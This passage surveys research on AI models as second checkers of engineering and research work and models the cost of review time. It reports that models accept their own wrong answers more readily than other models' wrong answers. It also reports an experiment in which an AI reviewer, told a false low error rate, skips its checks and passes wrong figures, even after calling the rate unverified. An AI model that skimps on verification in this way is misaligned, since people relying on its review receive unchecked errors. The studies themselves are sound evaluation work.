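Using a model from a different company does not guarantee a different pattern of errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which of 38 models make similar errors. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts, as a zip program would, and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' answers together. The saving is larger when the answers have similar patterns. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they compared the savings with the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks.

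Pairs of models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, which is about half as much but still more than chance. This relationship held on all ten benchmarks, though the study can't show that it is causal. Differences in meaning alone, measured in the usual way, were almost unrelated to the overlap (0.141 and 0.139). Nobody has tried choosing checkers for engineering work by how much their answers differ.

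The overlap is a greater problem when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a new session and without being told which model had written the answer. Even after the researchers allowed for lenient judges and for errors that were easy to accept, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Opening a new chat therefore doesn't make the checker independent of the author. The result supports the Institution of Structural Engineers' rule that designers and checkers of certain highway structures should not use the same model.

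### AI systems as second checkers

Song's experiment is the most direct test of whether the second review should come from another model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 documents where all the reviews worked, the GPT-5.4 pair found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using different models.

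A weaker second model brought no such benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from Google, found 20% to 24% of the errors in a typical review, compared with 27% for Claude. Different models also raise new false alarms. The most common false alarm that Song attributed to differences between models was a claim that a feature or tool mentioned in the document did not exist. An AI checker trained only on an older edition of a design code might similarly reject a correct clause.

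The experiment has important limits. Song is the preprint's only author, the documents are in Korean, and Claude itself planted the errors. Claude's 56 came from the best of its three runs; the other two found 37 and 29. An office that tested its AI checker only once could get a very misleading detection rate.

All the reviewers were poor at detecting missing content. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, and Claude found 48% and 19%. A second model adds little protection against a type of error that both models often miss, even if it finds many other errors that the first model missed.

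Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness with more systems. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it, and ran the papers through nine configurations of general language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

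If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, almost certainly none of the 100 errors would have been missed by all of them. Multiplying the 11 miss rates gives an expected number of about 0.015. Pooling the systems' results was still very useful, because it found 22 errors beyond the 71 that the best system found. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

The best system alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems together made 3,641, many of which must be duplicates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and many of the extra comments may be correct because the original papers had problems of their own. Someone would still have to sort the comments, and a person faced with an average of 364 per paper might well overlook the useful ones. Litvak used a language model to match comments to the planted errors and only spot-checked the results.

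The test closest to engineering practice comes from a vendor, the Russian construction management platform Signal. In September 2026, Signal tested several models on a 40-page set of building documents with 14 known defects. According to CNews, in *ИИ смог выявить 93% контрольных дефектов в проектной документации* ("AI was able to identify 93% of test defects in design documents"), GPT-6 Astra found 13 of them. The model made 23 comments, of which an engineer confirmed 21, rejected one and considered one debatable.

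That is a remarkable result for a first check, but with only 14 defects in one set of documents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 66% to almost 100%. Signal also has an interest in the outcome because it is developing a checking product. The other models' results varied widely. Four runs of GPT-5.6-sol on the same documents produced between 5 and 12 comments. One of its best runs made 12 comments, all correct, but found only 8 of the 14 defects. A small model running on a local computer made 47 comments, of which the engineer confirmed one.

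The known defects were mostly contradictions within the documents that a careful reader could find, such as a drawing that disagreed with a parts list, a wrong total or a reference to the wrong sheet. CNews mentions no wrong site loads or missing load cases among them. Signal considers checks against design codes one of the hardest areas, because models that interpret the rules on their own raise more false alarms. A system like this could take over much of the tedious work of comparing sheets, but the 93% doesn't apply to errors that originate outside the sheets.

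### Four ways to make a second check more independent

An office can change the model, the method, the person or the inputs. The table shows what the first calculation and the check still have in common when only one of these changes.

| Second check | What changes | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Training and some habits of reasoning | Wrong or missing information in the brief; common textbook shortcuts; weakness at finding omissions |
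| Another method | The route from inputs to answer | The loads, dimensions and supports |
| Another person | Experience, and the ability to question the client or visit the site | The calculation sheet, if they follow it; professional habits |
| Fresh inputs | The values taken from maps, drawings and site records | Errors in those sources; the method of calculation |

Changing the model is the easiest option, and the experiments above suggest a moderate benefit if the second model is at least as capable as the first. Changing the method has a more specific effect. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 research papers and compared systems that only read the text with systems that could use tools. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when given the same instructions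 and the ability to write and run code. For mathematical errors, the rate rose from 55% to 71%.

For general problems, such as an abstract that contradicted the results, tools made no real difference (58% and 56%). Each of these percentages comes from about 45 errors, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because code is good for recalculating a number and helps little in noticing a contradiction in the text. A rough hand calculation can also be a different method, with the advantage that the engineer must decide how the ends of the beam behave.

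The same study offers some evidence that fresh inputs help. The researchers built a system called Skepthical that has to retrieve each cited paper and compare it with the claim. On astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. The advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature well. Training is unlikely to have covered the details of a support in one building's drawings, so going back to the source probably matters more for calculations.

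Knight and Leveson describe two earlier attempts to give programmers separate specifications. In one, the developers checked two independently written specifications for consistency before continuing to the next stage. In the other, a single person wrote the specification in three languages, which changed the wording without adding another opinion about what the program should do. An engineering office could copy the first, better approach by having two engineers separately list the loads, supports and load cases from the original documents and compare their lists before the AI system calculates anything. Sending the same brief to three models is closer to the single-author approach.

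Fresh inputs are especially valuable when they expose errors that both checkers miss. In the earlier example, two checkers left 10.6 of 50 errors, including 10 that neither could detect. If a person then compares the inputs with their sources and finds 60% of those 10, 4.6 errors remain, about as many as two independent checkers would have left.

There is less evidence about changing the person. Studies of people who check AI output measure how many errors they miss, but none described here tests whether an AI checker misses the same ones. Omissions are the obvious worry, since language models and the engineers in the Australian surveys both found few of them.

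An office can measure the overlap by planting errors and having two checkers look for them separately. Suppose it plants 100 errors and each checker finds 70%. Both would miss about 9 of the errors if their misses were independent, and about 21 if they shared the blind spot in the example. Those two cases are usually easy to tell apart. The test becomes less useful as the checkers improve. If each misses only 5%, and their misses are independent, both would miss an average of 0.25 of the 100 errors, and even a tenfold increase would produce only two or three joint misses.

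In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot show that separately written versions of a program fail independently when the program must almost never fail. They consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

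## Cost models: review time and the price of an accepted result

The cost per accepted result is the total time or money spent generating, checking and repairing results, divided by the number accepted. An office comparing ways of working also has to add the expected loss from errors that checking misses.

### Adding up the cost

Suppose an engineer needs g minutes to specify a calculation and have an AI system generate it, and v minutes to review the draft. In a share qd of cases, the draft is wrong and the reviewer notices, and the repair takes another r minutes. With g = 5, v = 20, r = 60, q = 5% and d = 70%, the time per result is

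g + v + qdr = 5 + 20 + 0.05 × 0.70 × 60 = 27.1 minutes.

Review makes up almost three-quarters of the total time. Halving the generation time would save 2.5 minutes, and halving the error rate would save about 1 minute, because repairs are rare. Halving the review time would save 10 minutes, but the reviewer would presumably find fewer errors.

False alarms add (1 − q)af, where f is the time needed to confirm that a flagged result is correct. If a = 10% and f = 15 minutes, they add 1.4 minutes. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of benefit payments, raising the time to check each flag, true or false, from five to 10 minutes reduced the cost advantage of adding AI flags to risk scores from sevenfold to 4.2-fold.

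An office could also discard flagged drafts instead of investigating them. It would then spend 25 minutes on each draft and accept 870 of 1,000, or 28.7 minutes per accepted result. Someone would still have to produce the other 130 calculations.

The last term is the expected loss from escaped errors, q(1 − d)L, where L is the average loss per escaped error. Many escaped errors cause no loss, because the structure has strength to spare, and a few cause very large ones. If one in 100 causes damage worth 10 million minutes of engineers' time (about $10 million at $60 an hour), L is 100,000 minutes, roughly a working year for one engineer. With 1.5% of results still wrong after checking, the expected loss is then 1,500 minutes per result. If an escaped error only means redrawing a few details, at 600 minutes, the expected loss is nine minutes per result. This term exceeds all the others combined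 once L is more than about 30 hours.

### The hand-made alternative

Hand calculations can also be wrong and need checking. Suppose one takes an engineer 60 minutes to write, 3% of such calculations contain an error, and a 20-minute check finds 80% of those errors. The total before losses is 81.4 minutes. The AI route takes 27.1 minutes including its check, so it is three times as fast. Comparing it with 60 minutes of unchecked handwork would understate the advantage, at 2.2 times as fast.

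The AI-generated calculations have a higher residual error rate than the hand-made ones, 1.5% compared with 0.6%. For every 1,000 results, using AI saves about 54,000 minutes but lets through nine more errors. It therefore saves time overall only if each escaped error leads to less than about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, of lost time on average.

Solomon Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost in *Counting the Bandages*, a single-author preprint from October 2026. It is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of wrong results. People who disagree about L can still agree on the break-even cost, then decide whether L is above or below it in their own work.

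Lijo calculates the break-even time for correcting a wrong answer in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got the right answer. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

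An office that wants its own break-even cost has to measure both times, because people estimate them poorly. In a study by the research organisation METR, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools and, according to Lijo, misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

Whether AI saves time under thorough checking also depends on whether the office would check hand-made calculations the same way. Ahuja argues that AI isn't worthwhile where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Suppose the check is an independent recalculation that takes 60 minutes, as long as the original. The AI route then takes about 65 minutes before repairs, compared with 60 minutes for unchecked handwork. But if the office would recalculate a colleague's work too, the handwork takes 120 minutes in total. AI then saves about 55 minutes of drafting, a smaller share of the total than with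 a quick check.

### How long to review

The sums above take the review time as given. Lijo treats it as a choice and looks for the time that minimises total cost. In his model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the mean time it takes to find an error that is present. A reviewer who spends k minutes finds 63% of errors, and one who spends 2k finds 86%. This formula comes from naval research on search in the 1940s, and it assumes that the searcher has no better idea after ten minutes of where the target is than at the start.

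A found error costs R minutes to repair, and an escaped one costs c minutes, the L of the earlier formula. Each extra minute of review costs one minute. In return, there is a chance of qe^(−V/k)/k that an error turns up in that minute, which saves c − R. The chance shrinks as the review goes on, and the reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives

threshold = k / (c − R)

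review time = k × ln(q / threshold).

If the error rate is below the threshold, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves, so not checking is the cheapest choice.

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. With these values, a draft with a 5% chance of being wrong warrants 8.9 minutes of review, and one with a 10% chance warrants 12.3 minutes.

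For a structural calculation, we might assume k = 20, R = 60, c = 100,000 and q = 5%. This k is close to the 22 minutes implied by the wind-load survey's 80% detection rate after 35 minutes. The threshold falls to 0.02%. The 5% error rate is 250 times that, so the review time is 20 × ln(250), or about 110 minutes. A draft that took five minutes to produce therefore needs more than five times the 20 minutes of review assumed at the start of this section.

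Making c ten times larger or smaller changes the review time by 46 minutes. The time needed to find an error matters more. The review time is 62 minutes when k is 10 and 193 minutes when k is 40.

The third column of the table follows the model for the structural example. The last column assumes that one error in five is undetectable however long reviewers look, perhaps because it is in the brief. Both columns show the sum of review costs, repair costs and expected losses.

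| Review time | Findable errors found | Expected total, all errors findable | Expected total, one in five not findable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 63% | 1,861 minutes | 2,493 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 83% | 906 minutes | 1,732 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 312 minutes | 1,261 minutes |
| 110 minutes | 99.6% | 133 minutes | 1,129 minutes |
| 150 minutes | 99.9% | 156 minutes | 1,155 minutes |

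The blind spot hardly changes the best review time, which falls from 110 to 106 minutes. But ten of every 1,000 results now go out wrong however long the reviewer spends on the sheet, and those ten account for most of the cost. If an engineer spent 15 minutes comparing the inputs with the maps and drawings and found 60% of the errors that were invisible on the sheet, that would save about 600 minutes per result, far more than extra time on the sheet would save.

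The best review time also depends on the shape of the detection curve. The S-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate the wind-load survey also reaches 80% at 35 minutes, but it levels off at 85%. With that curve, the best review time is 57 minutes instead of 110, and 7.6 of every 1,000 results stay wrong instead of 0.2. An office can't determine which curve its reviewers follow from a detection rate measured at 35 minutes alone, so 110 minutes is a rough guide at best. Both curves still support a review longer than 20 minutes when the stakes are this high.

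### Whether a better model makes checked work cleaner

Lijo concludes from his formulas that a reviewer who knows the drafts' error rate and chooses the best review time lets through errors at exactly the threshold rate, whatever the initial error rate was. In his example, a model that improves from 10% to 1% wrong drafts cuts the review time from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but 0.85% of the results are still wrong after review in both cases. A better model therefore shortens review, but it improves the quality of the results only when its error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops.

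The logic is sound within the model. In practice, an office that buys a more accurate system will probably want to check less, and it may end up with the same residual error rate as before.

The conclusion fails, however, when some errors are impossible to find. In the structural example with the blind spot, 1.02% of results go out with an error when the error rate is 5%. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, only 0.12% do, even though the reviewer spends 60 minutes on the review instead of 106. Only a lower error rate or a different kind of check protects against errors that the reviewer can't see.

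The conclusion can also be too optimistic because it assumes that k stays the same as models improve. Improvements tend to remove the easily found errors first, and people are worse at noticing errors when they are rare. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the mean time to find an error doubles from 20 to 40 minutes. The best review time then falls by nine minutes to 101, instead of by the 46 minutes expected with a constant k, and twice as many errors escape.

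The model also allows at most one error per draft. If a faulty draft contains three unrelated errors, each costing c, the best review time in the structural example rises by 20 × ln(3), or about 22 minutes. A reviewer who signs off after correcting the first error would leave the other two in place.

Lijo tested some of these assumptions. If a draft has at most one error and the reviewer stops after finding it, the escape rate in his example is 0.60% at an error rate of 30% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more errors escape with the more accurate model. With two other detection curves, the review time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate varies.

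A more robust result concerns reviewers who trust the AI too much. If the reviewer believes that the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks a little, the model predicts m times as many escaped errors and an increase in total cost of

k × (m − 1 − ln m).

With m = 10, the reviewer in the structural example saves 46 minutes of checking but causes losses that leave the office 134 minutes worse off per result. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten leaves the office only 28 minutes worse off. An office that is unsure of its error rate should therefore assume a high one, at least until it has enough clean results to justify less checking. For a threshold of 0.02%, it needs about 15,000 clean results.

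### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another model drafted short briefs with three financial figures for each of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

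When told the true error rate, the reviewer did roughly what those prices implied. At 2%, three-quarters of the reviews included no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews checked every line, and at 10% and above, all did. Overall, 96% of the reviews used either no lookups or all nine, whereas the model predicts that review time increases gradually with the error rate. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

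In the main test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the reviewer was told this rate, it let no wrong figure through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the values in the instructions, the skipped lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief, while the errors caused an expected loss of 135 minutes per brief.

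The reviewer was no worse at recognising errors when it trusted the drafts. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed errors only in reviews where it never looked up such a line. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

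This is evidence about one AI model that follows arithmetic in its instructions. It doesn't show that engineers would respond to a stated error rate the same way. The task was also much easier than a calculation review, because nine lookups caught every planted error. But the result gives offices that use AI reviewers a reason to be careful with prompt phrases such as "this tool is 99% accurate".

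In the study's small cost comparison, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 20 briefs and Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them all without being told anything about the drafts. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. Neither arm produced any errors. The review had no errors to find, since all 140 unaltered Haiku briefs across the study were correct.

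### Review times for professional work

Researchers have measured review times for office work in general. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for OpenAI on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, which include mechanical and industrial engineers but not structural engineers. Professionals in these occupations estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts reviewed these estimates. Judging a finished piece of work took 109 minutes, or 27% as long.

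GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. Suppose an expert reviews every draft and redoes the whole task whenever the draft falls short. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, the average is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster. The same model is 90 times faster if nobody reviews its work. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts won only 12.5% of the time, trying the model once made the work slower than not using AI.

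Assuming a complete redo understates the speedup from GPT-5. Other experts most often rated the losing drafts acceptable but weaker, and an engineer would often correct such a draft instead of starting again. Lijo shows that the speedup would be 3.56 if repairs took no time, so the true figure for this way of working lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits the time to review human work, the possibility that the human work is also unsatisfactory, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Adding a 109-minute review to everything the experts make by hand, including the redone tasks, raises the speedup from 1.12 to 1.20. Including the cost of catastrophic mistakes could reverse the result. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic if used in real life, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer catches them all.

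GPT-5 is now an old model. In a 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, the same researchers report that the best model matched or beat the experts in about 74% of comparisons. If the 2025 times were unchanged, that share would give speedups of 1.85 for one attempt and 2.6 for repeated attempts. These are rough estimates, because the 74% includes ties and the poster gives no new times. Even a perfect, instant model could not give a speedup above 3.7 unless review became faster.

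*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who actually used AI on the same 220 tasks took about 23% less time than experts without AI (1.3 times as fast). Their time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 5% more time to 46% less, and the interval appears to cover only tasks on which an AI system working alone also did well.

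The assisted work seems to have been better too. GLM 5.2, the strongest of the models tested, matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. Another AI model judged the work, and its judgements agreed with those of human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. If the result holds, AI can save time without increasing errors, although a higher grade for the whole deliverable doesn't show that every number in it is right.

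In the same study, running GLM 5.2 cost an average of $1.92 per task, compared with $86 for an expert's review time in the 2025 study. Zeinali and colleagues also estimate that the model saves 1.64 hours of expert time per task when it works alone. That estimate includes no time for a person to review the output, so it is of little use for work that somebody has to sign.

### What level of design checking pays

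In *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989), Stewart and Melchers compared levels of checking for the steel rafter of a portal frame building and chose the level with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the decision-maker, so a loss that would ruin a small firm can count for more than its monetary value. Their model can represent a designer with or without insurance.

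In Stewart and Melchers' model, the best strategy was a thorough self-check followed by an overview check. Adding one independent design check was worthwhile only if a failure was likely to be catastrophic. In both this model and Lijo's, more checking is justified when an escaped error costs more, but Lijo's adds minutes to the same check, while this one adds a second person doing a different kind of check. Stewart and Melchers' approach seems closer to what an office needs, because some errors can't be found by spending more time on the same check.

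Stewart and Melchers' result is harder to apply to AI-generated calculations because it relies on the designer thoroughly checking their own work. The engineer who requests an AI calculation did not write it, and having the AI system check its own work is a doubtful substitute. When Ahuja compared the self-verifying configurations with the plain ones, accuracy rose in 4 cases and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the self-check, an overview check is a weaker safeguard than the one Stewart and Melchers found optimal.

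The level of checking that is best for the designer may also be too low for everyone else. Insurance can cover much of a designer's loss, and a collapse can injure people who had no say in how much checking the designer paid for. This is a good reason for authorities to prescribe checks, as CG 300 does for highway structures.

Actual review times are much shorter than the 110 minutes in the structural example. US firms reported spending about 5% of design time on review for buildings and 15% to 40% for bridges. At those shares, a calculation that takes an hour by hand would get 3 minutes of review for a building and 9 to 24 minutes for a bridge. With Lijo's formula and the same k and q, 3 minutes is the best choice only if an escaped error causes a loss equivalent to about nine hours of work, and 24 minutes only if the loss is about 23 hours. These thresholds assume that 5% of hand-made calculations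 are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the nine-hour threshold rises to 40 hours.

These implied costs look low for a structural error. But firms don't spread their review evenly, and an average of 3 minutes can include an hour on a transfer beam and nothing on most purlins. Some errors are also found later, during detailing or on site, before they do harm. The comparison suggests that uniform review at 5% of design time would be too little for critical members, but it is weaker evidence about firms that choose carefully what to review.

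The 110 minutes would cost about $98 at the average hourly value of $54 implied by the figures from Patwardhan and colleagues. They based the hourly value on median wages and note that experienced professionals probably cost more. A firm's fee for an independent check would also have to cover overheads and liability.

All these calculations count only the reviewer's own time. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay to other work, because every draft under review keeps the next one waiting. In that model, too, review time rises with the logarithm of the cost of an escaped error, but it falls as the queue grows. If each minute of review in the structural example causes a delay worth another minute of the reviewer's time, the best review time drops from 110 to about 97 minutes, and twice as many errors escape.

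The software company studied by He and colleagues had a review queue because its output grew about twice as fast as its number of reviewers. An office that generates calculations faster than it can check them has a financial reason to shorten each review, even if the drafts are no better than before. Adding reviewers would make each minute of review delay other work less, so it could lower the residual error rate even if people checked in the same way.
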